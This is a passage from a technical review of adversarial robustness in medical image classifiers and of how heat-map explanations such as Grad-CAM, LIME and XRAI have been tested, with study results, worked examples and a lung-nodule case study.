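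The naive baseline is a problem in medicine. In the invented table in the first section, a program that always answered "no nodule" was more accurate than the classifier, so A − N is negative before any attack. The measure makes sense for nodules only if the test set has similar numbers of films in each class, or if the vertical axis shows a different score, such as the area under the ROC curve with a baseline of 0.5.

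### Why small changes were enough

In 2019, Ma and colleagues asked whether medical networks are easier to fool than networks for everyday photographs. On chest, eye and skin images, PGD and the other iterative attacks reduced accuracy below 1% while changing each pixel by at most 1/255. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on everyday photographs often needed changes of more than 8/255. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the earlier attacks had to produce one particular wrong class, whereas those of Ma and colleagues could produce any wrong class, which is easier.

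Having more classes also made their chest networks easier to mislead. FGSM with a budget of 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 3.0% on a network that also had to recognise masses and nodules, compared with 16.3% on the pneumothorax network. The network with more classes was already less accurate before the attack, at 84% compared with 94%.

One of their two explanations for the vulnerability is texture. They mapped how strongly each pixel affects the loss and found that some medical images have much larger sensitive areas than everyday photographs, including tissue unrelated to the disease. They call this a partial answer, since everyday photographs can have complex textures too.

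The other explanation, which they consider more important, is that the networks are too large for the task. Researchers usually take a network built to distinguish a thousand kinds of object and retrain it to distinguish two kinds of film. Ma and colleagues found that medical images produced simpler patterns of activity inside such a network than photographs did. They also plotted the loss as they moved images step by step in two adversarial directions, and it rose steeply around the medical images but stayed nearly flat around the photographs. But every network in the study was the same size, so the plots don't show that size causes the steep rise.

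Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) varied network size in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, comparing a plain five-layer network with four ResNets of 8 to 50 layers. All five were about equally accurate on unaltered images. The table gives their accuracy under PGD, with a different budget for each kind of image.

| Images | Five-layer | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
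|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 88.4% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Skin | 92.6% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Retinal scan | 78.4% | 55.9% | 35.2% | 38.0% | 36.1% |

The smallest network, with five layers, did best every time, often by a large margin, though Rodriguez and colleagues chose the budgets that gave the widest gap between the best and worst networks. It also differs from the others in design, so its lead may not come from size alone. ResNet-8 came second on all three tasks, but among networks with 20 or more layers, extra depth made a consistent difference only on chest films.

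The order changed after adversarial training. ResNet-8 was best on chest films, with 82% under attack compared with 61% for ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 was best on retinal scans, with 68% compared with 47%. Even with ordinary training, Paschali and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which the compact MobileNet lost more accuracy than the deep Inception networks. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that users who cannot defend a network choose the smallest one that performs adequately. That advice fits their data for ordinary training, but the evidence as a whole does not support a general rule about size.

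### Telling altered images from ordinary ones

Ma and colleagues also found that adversarial medical images were easy to detect. They trained a simple classifier on the outputs of each diagnostic network's second-last layer to separate altered from unaltered images. Its area under the ROC curve was above 98% for all four attacks and all three kinds of image. A detector trained only on FGSM images recognised the other attacks perfectly. Earlier studies they cite found that comparable detectors for everyday photographs often stay below 80% for some attacks.

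They think this is because the perturbations disturb wide areas outside the lesion. A medical network normally responds to a few simple patterns, so the disturbance stands out. They therefore argue that such images are not adversarial in a pathological sense, and they urge care in using them to evaluate medical networks. This is a problem for the benchmark, because if altered films produce activity inside the network that no ordinary film produces, errors on them may be poor evidence of errors on ordinary films. The altered films still show how steeply the network's score changes with small changes to an image.

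Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakubowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, use a simpler detector that needs no training. They add weak random noise to the image and measure how far the score moves. Noise hardly affects the score of an ordinary image, but it disrupts a finely tuned perturbation, so the score of an attacked image returns towards its original value. They repeat this eight times, take the median, and flag the image if the change exceeds two standard deviations of the changes in unaltered images. Averaged over three networks, four attacks and three kinds of image, the detector flagged 94.8% of successful attacks and 3.0% of unaltered images.

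The 94.8% excludes failed attacks and images that the network had misclassified from the start. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included them for one chest network, the detector flagged 86.1%. Their attacks also stopped as soon as the class changed, which leaves an image close to the boundary, where a little noise can push it back. Detection generally weakens when an attack targets the detector as well as the classifier. The researchers argue that nobody can adapt an attack to their method, but they didn't test an adapted attack. Where nobody is attacking, a 3% false-alarm rate means 30 false warnings per 1,000 films.

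### When a failed attack proves little

A search can miss adversarial examples, so the accuracy that remains after an attack is only an upper limit on the classifier's adversarial robustness, and a poor search makes that limit too high.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies of chest X-ray classifiers. Fourteen used attacks that can be strong, such as PGD, but ran them for few steps and allowed only small changes to the image. Every study used only one dataset, nine considered only two classes, and nine tested only one network design.

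Ghamizi and colleagues' own experiments, on networks trained to recognise 18 findings, also show signs of a poor search. The share of cases in which the network's top-ranked finding was correct rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as they raised the budget from 0.5/255 to larger values. If the attack had always found the worst allowed change, this share could not have risen, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The researchers suspect that 25 steps were too few for the larger search. Another possible reason is that the attack raised the total error over all findings, which can happen without displacing a correct top-ranked finding.

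They also tried a version of PGD that pushes the network towards findings that rarely occur together, such as infiltration with pneumothorax. This lowered one network's figure from 13.8% to 2.7%, so the first attack had clearly not found the worst case.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) raises the same doubt with an experiment on CT. The researchers attacked a model observer, a program that judges image quality in place of a human reader. Hospitals could use such a program to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives usable scans. The researchers had 30,000 images of a plastic phantom with faint cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide. The program rates its certainty that a cylinder is present from 0 to 3 and marks the position.

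FGSM changed up to 75% of the ratings with alterations that people could not see. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed only 52%, although it had no fixed limit on the size of its alterations and a thorough search without one should change nearly all the ratings. The search may well have failed to find alterations that would have worked, though Balli and colleagues present the lower figure as a trade-off for smaller, less visible alterations. The program produces a single number, which they had to convert into four artificial class scores to run the attack, and this may have made the search harder.

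After adversarial training, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed only 7% of ratings, but this is a poor estimate of the remaining weakness because the attack had failed on almost half the images before any defence was in place. FGSM still changed about 60% of ratings at a budget of 0.1, though it almost never succeeded at budgets up to about 0.01. The training therefore helped against small changes, and it did not reduce the program's agreement with human readers.

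Balli and colleagues then compared 93 measures of brightness and texture in 723 pairs of original and altered images. Most of the measures barely changed. Cluster shade, a measure of asymmetry in how neighbouring grey levels combine, changed the most, rising by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the rating. Balli and colleagues conclude that the program relies on fine texture. The comparison shows which measures change along with the program's errors, but an experiment that altered texture alone would be better evidence.

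### Hidden gradients

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so they fail to find existing adversarial examples if the gradient carries no information. Researchers call such a gradient hidden or masked. Suppose the linear classifier from the previous section first rounds every pixel to a whole grey level. Rounding removes any minute change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero. FGSM then returns the original image, and the tester would report perfect stability. But rounding does not remove a change of one grey level per pixel, which moves *z* from 1 to −1.57. The tester can find that change by computing the gradient as if there were no rounding.

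Random steps inside a network can cause a similar problem, because the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. The tester can average the gradient over many runs. Woods and colleagues describe several defences based on random or non-differentiable steps that other researchers later broke with attacks that took those steps into account. They also mention a defence that removed noise from its inputs and won a competition in 2017. It had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks computed on an undefended network.

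Some results are warning signs of hidden gradients or a weak search. A one-step attack may beat one with many steps, as in the CT experiment. Errors may become rarer as the budget grows, as in the chest X-ray experiment. Perturbations computed on another network may also work better than those computed on the target. This happened with Ghamizi and colleagues' network trained on three combined collections, which kept 4.8% accuracy under direct attack but only 2.3% to 2.5% under perturbations from other networks.

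### One budget and one number

Even with a thorough search, testing at a single budget may not distinguish between networks. At 1/255, every chest network tested by Ma and colleagues had 0% accuracy under PGD, so results at that budget cannot show which was the most stable. A much smaller budget might not have affected any of them. Testing must cover a range of budgets to find where one network begins to fail and another does not.

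"Success rate" can also mean different things. Suppose a hypothetical classifier is right on 70 of 100 films before an attack and on 14 afterwards.

- Accuracy under attack is 14%.
- The drop is 56 percentage points.
- The success rate is 80% if the tester counts only the 70 films that the classifier had got right.
- The success rate is 86% if she counts every wrong answer, including the 30 films that were already wrong.

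Under the last definition, the success rate can include errors that the attack did not cause. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) used this definition in a study of 3,500 combinations of network, image collection, attack and budget. The success rate hardly changed as the budget rose from 2/255 to 32/255. For convolutional networks attacked directly, it stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. Its correlation with the size of the perturbation was 0.03.

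Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate and perturbation size measure different things and that testers should report both. The advice is sensible, but their experiment supports it only weakly. They used networks pre-trained on everyday photographs without retraining them on the medical tasks. These networks probably gave mostly wrong answers before any attack, so the flat success rate may just be their ordinary error rate. Structural similarity, signal-to-noise ratio and perturbation size were also so closely correlated (0.87 or more in absolute value) that reporting all three adds little to reporting one.

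The choice of measure can change which network looks best. Ghamizi and colleagues compared six networks of the same design, each trained on a different collection of chest films. When they attacked each network directly and looked only at the top-ranked finding, the network trained on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) came first. When they counted how many of the correct findings were in the top three, the network trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection, came first. In the attack towards rare combinations, a third network never ranked the correct finding first but had the smallest average error in its scores.

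The test films mattered just as much. The NIH network kept 13.8% accuracy on NIH films, 34.4% on films from another US collection and 3.3% on PadChest films. Anyone who claims that one network is more robust than another needs to specify the films, the attack and the score.

Another weakness of these figures is that Ghamizi and colleagues do not report the same scores for unaltered films. The NIH network scored 15.7% to 15.8% under perturbations from five different networks, a range so narrow that the perturbations may have had almost no effect. If so, the ranking might partly reflect how accurate the networks were on unaltered films.

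### AutoAttack and certified bounds

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, deals with several of these problems. It runs four attacks on each image. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, so a tester cannot weaken them by choosing a bad one. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The fourth makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores, so it still works when the gradient is hidden. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four attacks.

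Ghamizi and colleagues call AutoAttack good practice, although they used PGD. The 2026 studies by Balli, Curl, Malatyński and their co-authors also used older attacks. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robustness, and a network with random steps or a built-in detector needs an attack designed for it. One of AutoAttack's loss functions requires at least three classes, so a tester has to modify it for a "nodule" or "no nodule" classifier.

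A certified bound approaches the problem from the other side, with a guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Woods and colleagues describe the method of Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. For two classes, if the winning class receives a share *p* of the votes, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

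R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. Because the method estimates *p* from a limited number of copies, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 25 grey levels, and 99% of the votes agree. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is 0.233. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 256 × 256 image, alters each pixel by only 0.23 of a grey level. Changes larger than R may or may not alter the answer.

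The guarantee applies to the vote, not the original network, and it means that the answer is stable but not necessarily correct. To widen the guarantee, the developers would have to add more noise, which could hide the small, faint nodules the classifier is supposed to find. The vote also takes about 100 runs of the network for every film.

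## How heat maps explain a diagnosis, and how they have been tested

Researchers can make a heat map, also called a saliency map, in several ways. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, notes that researchers often use Grad-CAM, the best-known method, because its output is easy to visualise. The methods measure different things, so two methods applied to the same film and network can highlight different places without either being wrong.

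### Three ways to make a heat map

The simplest heat map is the plain input gradient. FGSM uses the gradient to choose the direction in which to change each pixel, while a heat map uses it to choose how strongly to colour each pixel. The program computes how fast the network's output *z* changes as pixel *i* becomes brighter, and ignores the sign:

map_i = | ∂z / ∂x_i |

A strong colour at a pixel means that changing the pixel slightly would move the score a lot, not that the pixel produced the score. In the linear classifier described earlier, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, so its gradient map is one flat colour for every film, with or without a nodule. The map shows the classifier's sensitivity exactly, but nobody could use it to find a nodule.

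Gradient maps of deep networks do differ between films, but they often look like speckle. Researchers have developed several variants, which appear in the tests below:

- SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.
- XRAI adds up integrated gradients within regions of the image and ranks whole regions.
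- Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the layers.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a grid that shows where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how fast *z* changes with every cell of filter *k*'s grid, Aᵏ, and averages these rates over the *n* cells. The average is the filter's weight:

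α_k = (1/n) Σ_ij ∂z / ∂Aᵏ_ij

It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

map_ij = max( 0, Σ_k α_k Aᵏ_ij )

Suppose two filters each have a 2 × 2 grid. Filter 1 has a value of 4 in the top left cell, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 0.5. Filter 2 has a value of 2 in both bottom cells, zeros elsewhere and a weight of −0.25. The weighted totals are 2 in the top left, 0 in the top right and −0.5 in each bottom cell. Only the top left cell gets any colour, because only its total is positive. Grad-CAM therefore shows where the network found patterns that, on average, raise the score for the chosen class.

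The program enlarges this small grid to the size of the film, so the map is coarse. Many common networks reduce an image of 224 × 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 × 7 cells. On a film 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm wide, so even a 3 cm nodule is smaller than one cell.

Averaging the gradients can also mislead. Filter 1's weight of 0.5 could be the average of a gradient of −1 in the top left cell and +1 in each of the other three. A stronger response in the top left would lower the score, but Grad-CAM still colours that cell. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, gets −4 in the top left and leaves it blank. The two methods agree for networks that average each grid just before a final linear step, because the gradient is then the same in every cell.

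LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the network's scores, not its weights. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the film into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar brightness.
2. Make many copies of the film, each with a random selection of superpixels covered, for example in grey.
3. Run every copy through the network and record the score.
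4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which superpixels were visible, and colour the superpixels with the largest weights.

The fit chooses a constant *b* and one weight w_j per superpixel to minimise

Σ_k π_k ( score_k − b − Σ_j w_j m_kj )²

where m_kj is 1 if superpixel *j* is visible in copy *k* and 0 if not, and π_k gives more influence to copies that resemble the original.

Suppose a film has two superpixels, A and B. The classifier's score is 0.9 with both visible, 0.3 without A, 0.8 without B and 0.2 without either. LIME's linear model fits these scores perfectly, with a weight of 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. Now suppose each superpixel contains a nodule, and the score stays at 0.9 unless both are covered, when it falls to 0.2. If all four copies of the film count equally, the best fit gives each superpixel a weight of 0.35, although covering either one alone changes nothing.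 LIME estimates a superpixel's average effect over many partly covered copies of the film, which can differ from its effect on the actual film.

Woods and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM and LIME both use a linear approximation to describe a non-linear network, and that the papers that introduced them did not examine whether an explanation still holds for a slightly different image.

### Agreement with a radiologist and faithfulness to the network

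A heat map can be judged on localisation, which is how well the coloured area matches a radiologist's outline of the disease, and on faithfulness, which is whether the map correctly shows what the network used. A faithful map can miss the disease entirely, as in the example of the hospital's marker.

A map can also match the outline without being faithful. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) included in their comparison a "map" made without a classifier. They averaged the disease outlines from their training and validation films and used the result for every new patient, which amounts to guessing that the disease is wherever it usually is.

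They compared this average mask with eight heat-map methods on two collections of chest radiographs, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They scored each by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline or box, and recall is the share of pixels inside the outline or box that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1.

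| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best heat map) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients (worst heat map) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI was significantly better than the average mask. Grad-CAM did about as well as the average mask on pneumothorax and worse on pneumonia. A good localisation score may therefore partly reflect where a disease usually appears, and it needs to be compared with a baseline like the average mask before it is used as evidence about the network.

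CheXlocalize is a public set of chest films on which two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. Three others outlined them again to show how closely people agree, and the study used that agreement as the baseline for testing seven heat-map methods. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. The study measured overlap (the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover) and counted a hit when a map's strongest point lay inside the reference outline.

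On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24% lower than the human readers', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, the category that includes nodules, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hits. The estimates for lesions are imprecise because the test set had few of them, but a wide gap would be expected from such coarse maps. Across all findings, localisation tended to be worse for those that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM did better than the readers on consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), with more than twice their overlap, so the human baseline was rather low for some findings.

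High accuracy did not ensure good localisation. For support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the area under the classifier's ROC curve was 0.969, but the strongest point of the heat map fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. The network may have used something else on the film, or Grad-CAM may not have accurately shown what the network used. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell which explanation was right, and no comparison of the maps with outlines can determine this.

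### Randomising the network

A researcher can test a heat map's faithfulness by changing the network and checking whether the map changes too. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They illustrate it with a function of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂) and therefore changes when the weights change. A method whose maps stay the same when the weights change cannot be showing what the network learned.

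In the parameter-randomisation test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, either in a cascade from the layer nearest the output back to the pixels, or one layer at a time with the others left intact. After each step they compared the new map with the original. They also ran a data-randomisation test, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes alongside the first. This test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training images. They measured similarity by the rank correlation of the pixels, structural similarity and a comparison of edge directions.

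Some maps barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using a classifier. On a radiograph, such a map would trace the ribs and heart, so it might look anatomically sensible even if the network had learned nothing. The review overstates the result when it concludes that guided backpropagation is independent of the network's parameters. Adebayo's group made a similar claim in an early version of their paper and later corrected it.

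Arun and colleagues, including Adebayo, ran the cascading randomisation test on an Inception V3 network for chest films. To set a threshold for change, they measured how similar each method's maps were for random pairs of test films. A method passed if randomising the whole network altered the map at least as much as switching to a different film. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed on both.

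XRAI failed on both, although it had located the diseases best. One likely reason is that XRAI takes its regions from the image, so their shapes remain when the network's weights are randomized. Training still made a difference, since XRAI located both diseases better with the trained network than with the random one. SmoothGrad's maps for pneumonia, however, matched the radiologists' boxes better with the random network than with the trained one.

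XRAI localised disease better than any other method but failed a basic check of faithfulness. Grad-CAM passed that check but located disease no better than an average of old outlines. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, found a slightly different pattern in networks for bone and joint images. Five methods, including both XRAI and Grad-CAM, passed their sensitivity test, but none met all four of their criteria.

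The conflicting results for XRAI are consistent with the objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. The researchers built images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave clearly different maps for a random network. When an image has one object on an empty background, a map of almost any network will highlight that object, so the test can reject a method that works. Chest films do not have empty backgrounds, so this objection applies less to the tests by Arun and colleagues than to tests on simple pictures.

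Passing the test is weak evidence that a heat map explains a diagnosis. A program that turned the network's weights into random speckle would pass easily, because different weights would produce different speckle.

### Removing what the map highlights

A deletion test examines faithfulness more directly. The tester removes parts of the image in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall faster than when the tester removes parts at random.

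In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a vision transformer that classified breasts on MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. This kind of network divides an image into patches and computes attention weights, which control how much each patch draws on the others. DINOv3, a large network pre-trained on general images, processed the patches, and a smaller network then combined the slices of each scan.

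Poolpol and colleagues tried four ways of removing a patch. They replaced it with an extreme black value, an extreme white value or the darkest value in the scan, or they used attention masking, which leaves the patch out of the calculation. The table gives the average area under the confidence curve, where a lower value means that confidence fell faster and the map is more faithful. Gradient Attention Rollout, a method for transformers, combines attention weights with gradients.

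| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, covering the scan in a random order did about as well as following any heat map. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to how unnatural the altered scans were. The black value lay far outside the range of real scans, so the network's confidence probably fell regardless of where the patches were. With attention masking, the methods differed clearly, and the same maps did much better than a random order. LIME also covers parts of the image, so its maps may also depend on the choice of filler.

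HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here, even though it was designed to be more faithful. Nobody could have predicted this ranking from the malignant scan that the researchers show, because HiResCAM and all the other methods that explain one chosen class highlighted the lesion.

The comparison also depended on whether a map explains one class or the network's activity in general. Plain attention weights are not tied to a class, so the researchers made the other maps comparable by averaging each one over the three classes. Grad-CAM's score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from its maps being specific to one class.

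Poolpol and colleagues' network classified only 57% of the 116 test samples correctly. They argue that this doesn't matter because faithfulness concerns what a network does, whether or not it is right. That fits the definition of faithfulness, but the ranking may still be different for a better network. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* also reports that random masks sometimes beat established methods on one of its two quantitative measures, using maps from convolutional and other networks on brain MRI and COVID-19 chest films.

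Deletion tests favour methods that estimate how removing part of an image changes the classifier's output. A gradient map describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, so it can be accurate about that effect and still score badly.

### Separating the map from the answer

Heat maps can also be tested with adversarial images, because a tester can include the heat map in the optimisation. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023) looked for image changes that altered the prediction but not the heat map, and for changes that did the reverse. They trained two networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to recognise five findings on chest radiographs and tested seven heat-map methods on 202 films.

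In one test, the researchers searched for a small perturbation that reversed the network's answer but left the heat map unchanged. In the other, they kept the answer and moved the map's highlighted area to a square in the top right corner. They compared the maps by structural similarity. The ranges cover all seven methods and both networks.

| Aim of the perturbation | Area under ROC curve, before and after | Similarity to original map | Similarity to corner target |
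|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, same map | 0.88 → 0.01–0.05 | 0.76–0.88 | – |
| Same answer, new map | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.32–0.54 | 0.65–0.94 |

On one film, the predicted probability of atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps still highlighted much the same regions. Grad-CAM was the hardest map to move to the corner, at 0.65, but its similarity to the original map still dropped to 0.32. Zhang and colleagues found that maps from different methods can agree with one another and still fail to reflect the prediction, so using several methods at once is not a safeguard.

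The mathematics makes both results less surprising. For a small perturbation δ, the answer and the gradient map change by roughly

change in z ≈ Σ_i g_i δ_i

change in g ≈ H δ

where g is the gradient and H is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel. In the linear classifier, H is zero. One grey level per pixel was enough to reverse its answer, but the gradient map stayed exactly the same.

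The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) is an example of the opposite case. Its value never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), varies between 11 and −9. Moving x from 0 to about 0.003 hardly changes the value but reverses the sign of the slope. A deep network can have many such ripples, and a search can find them.

The gradient map of a linear classifier shows the classifier's sensitivity exactly, yet it would fail any test that requires the map to change with the answer. Failing such a test shows that a doctor can't use the map to explain why the network gave this answer and not the opposite one, but it doesn't show that the method miscalculated anything. The practical objection is stronger when the map moves to an empty corner of the image and the answer stays the same, because the doctor would look in the wrong place.

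Zhang and colleagues summarise both tests with a prediction-saliency correlation, which measures whether films with larger changes in the answer also have larger changes in the map. It ranges from −1 to 1, and no method exceeded 0.26 when the answer changed or 0.13 when the map changed. The values are low partly because the search was designed to change one and hold the other still. They describe the worst case, and the correlation on ordinary films may differ.

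The researchers also tested a commercial research prototype without access to its weights, using perturbations computed on three networks of their own. The average area under the curve fell by 8.6%, while the maps stayed very similar, with similarity scores above 0.88. The researchers conclude that the prototype's maps could be irrelevant to its output. This evidence is much weaker than the results on their own networks, because if most of the prototype's answers changed only a little, a faithful map would have changed only a little too.

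Two radiologists then looked at 270 pairs of original and altered films and tried to pick out the altered one. One was right 44.8% of the time and the other 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that the changes are hard to see. But guessing would give about 50%, and 23.3% is too far below that to be chance. If the radiologists had to choose one film from each pair, the second probably noticed a difference and mistook the altered film for the original.

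The lung-nodule check by Woods and colleagues is simpler, because it leaves the heat map out of the optimisation.

### How much these failures matter in use

A coarse map that points to the correct lung may still help a reader find something, even if its edges are wrong. It also takes almost no extra work to produce, whereas training a network to mark disease requires outlines that radiologists draw by hand. The CheXlocalize results support this argument for large findings with simple shapes. Maps also matched the outlines somewhat better when the classifier was more confident, though the correlation was weak (0.285 across all findings). The argument has little support for nodules, because they are small and lung lesions had the widest gap of all. Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network wherever the purpose is to locate disease, and their results on both collections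 support that choice.

Defenders can also say that worst-case films are rare, because nobody optimises the noise in an ordinary radiograph and random noise mostly cancels out, as the linear example showed. Zhang and colleagues established that misleading films exist very close to ordinary ones, but they did not measure how often a hospital would encounter one. The rarity of such films is therefore a valid objection to reading their results as an error rate.

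Heat maps also vary without an adversary. Arun and colleagues trained two Inception V3 networks separately on the same pneumothorax films and compared their maps. Structural similarity ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained to outline the disease. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, since two networks can reach similar accuracy using different evidence. Routine retraining of a hospital's software could therefore move the highlighted area on a patient's film even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

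## The lung-nodule experiment: an adversarial example set against two explanations

Woods and colleagues compared an adversarial perturbation of a lung nodule with two heat maps of the same nodule, and argued that the mismatch is evidence against the maps. They then trained networks differently, so that the adversarial examples could serve as explanations. Their article appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. The nodule experiment is in a preprint of the same work, *Reliable Classification Explanations via Adversarial Attacks on Robust Networks* (Woods, Chen and Teuscher, 2019).

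### The films and the classifier

The films came from a set of 247 chest radiographs published by the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology (JSRT). The set has 154 films that show a single nodule, with its position marked, and 93 that show none.

The network classified 256-by-256-pixel squares cut from the films. The preprint equates 143 pixels with 2.5 cm, so each square was about 4.5 cm wide, enough for a nodule and some of the tissue around it. On films with a nodule, the researchers chose squares whose centre lay on the nodule. On the other films, they chose squares at random. Benign and malignant nodules counted as one class.

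A random square may show the neck, the abdomen or the edge of the film, whereas a square centred on a nodule usually shows lung. The network could therefore use a shortcut, reducing its training error partly by recognising lung rather than nodules.

The network was a ResNet-44, a 44-layer design that the researchers also used for small everyday photographs. An early step averaged blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, shrinking the square to about 32 × 32. Because the scans varied a lot, the researchers adjusted every image to the same average brightness and contrast. The 247 films were very few for training a deep network, so they also slanted the training squares, rotated them by up to 45 degrees, changed their scale and covered random patches in black or white.

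The network's sensitivity was 66% under the lenient scoring rule from the first section, which allows five marks per film and counts a mark as a hit if it falls within 2.5 cm of the nodule's centre. Five circles of that radius cover 98 cm², or 8% of a film 35 cm square. If the lungs take up a third of the film, five well-spaced guesses inside them would find up to a quarter of the nodules. The network did much better than that, but the 66% does not measure false alarms, because the rule allows five marks on every film, with or without a nodule.

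The 66% figure is also imprecise. In another part of the work, the researchers trained on 199 of the films and tested on the remaining 48. If the 66% comes from the same split, it is based on about 30 nodules, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 80%. This classifier is not a good example of what nodule software can do.

### The argument from overlap

Woods and colleagues applied LIME and Grad-CAM to one square containing a nodule. They found that the superpixels LIME selected made no intuitive sense. Grad-CAM gave a smoother map, and a reader might reasonably infer from it that the network had used the nodule's high-contrast edge.

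They then computed an adversarial example for the same network and the same square, searching for the smallest root-mean-square change that would make the network's answer wrong. While the answer was correct, each step changed the pixels to lower the score of the correct class. Once the answer was wrong, each step shrank the perturbation. After 450 steps, they kept the smallest perturbation that had produced a wrong answer. The change was invisible but completely altered the network's output. The preprint reports "no correlation in overlap" between the perturbation and the region that Grad-CAM highlighted, and a poor match with LIME. It concludes that neither method reliably shows the main factors behind the network's output.

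Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A reliable heat map marks the pixels that dominate the network's answer.
2. If some pixels dominate the answer, the smallest change that reverses it falls mainly on those pixels.
3. For this nodule, the change fell mainly elsewhere.

The argument depends on what "dominate" means. It could mean that removing these pixels would lower the score most, which is roughly what LIME estimates, or that changing them slightly would move the score most, which is what an adversarial search exploits. The argument works only if the two meanings coincide, and they don't, even in a classifier with three pixels.

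### A counterexample with three pixels

Suppose a classifier multiplies three pixel values by the weights 2, −2 and 1, adds the products, and reports a nodule if the total is above zero.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −2 | 1 | |
| Brightness | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (weight × brightness) | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Smallest change that brings the score to zero | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 |
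| Brightness after the change | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, is proportional to the weights:

δ = −z · w / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) = −(2.25 / 9) · (2, −2, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.25)

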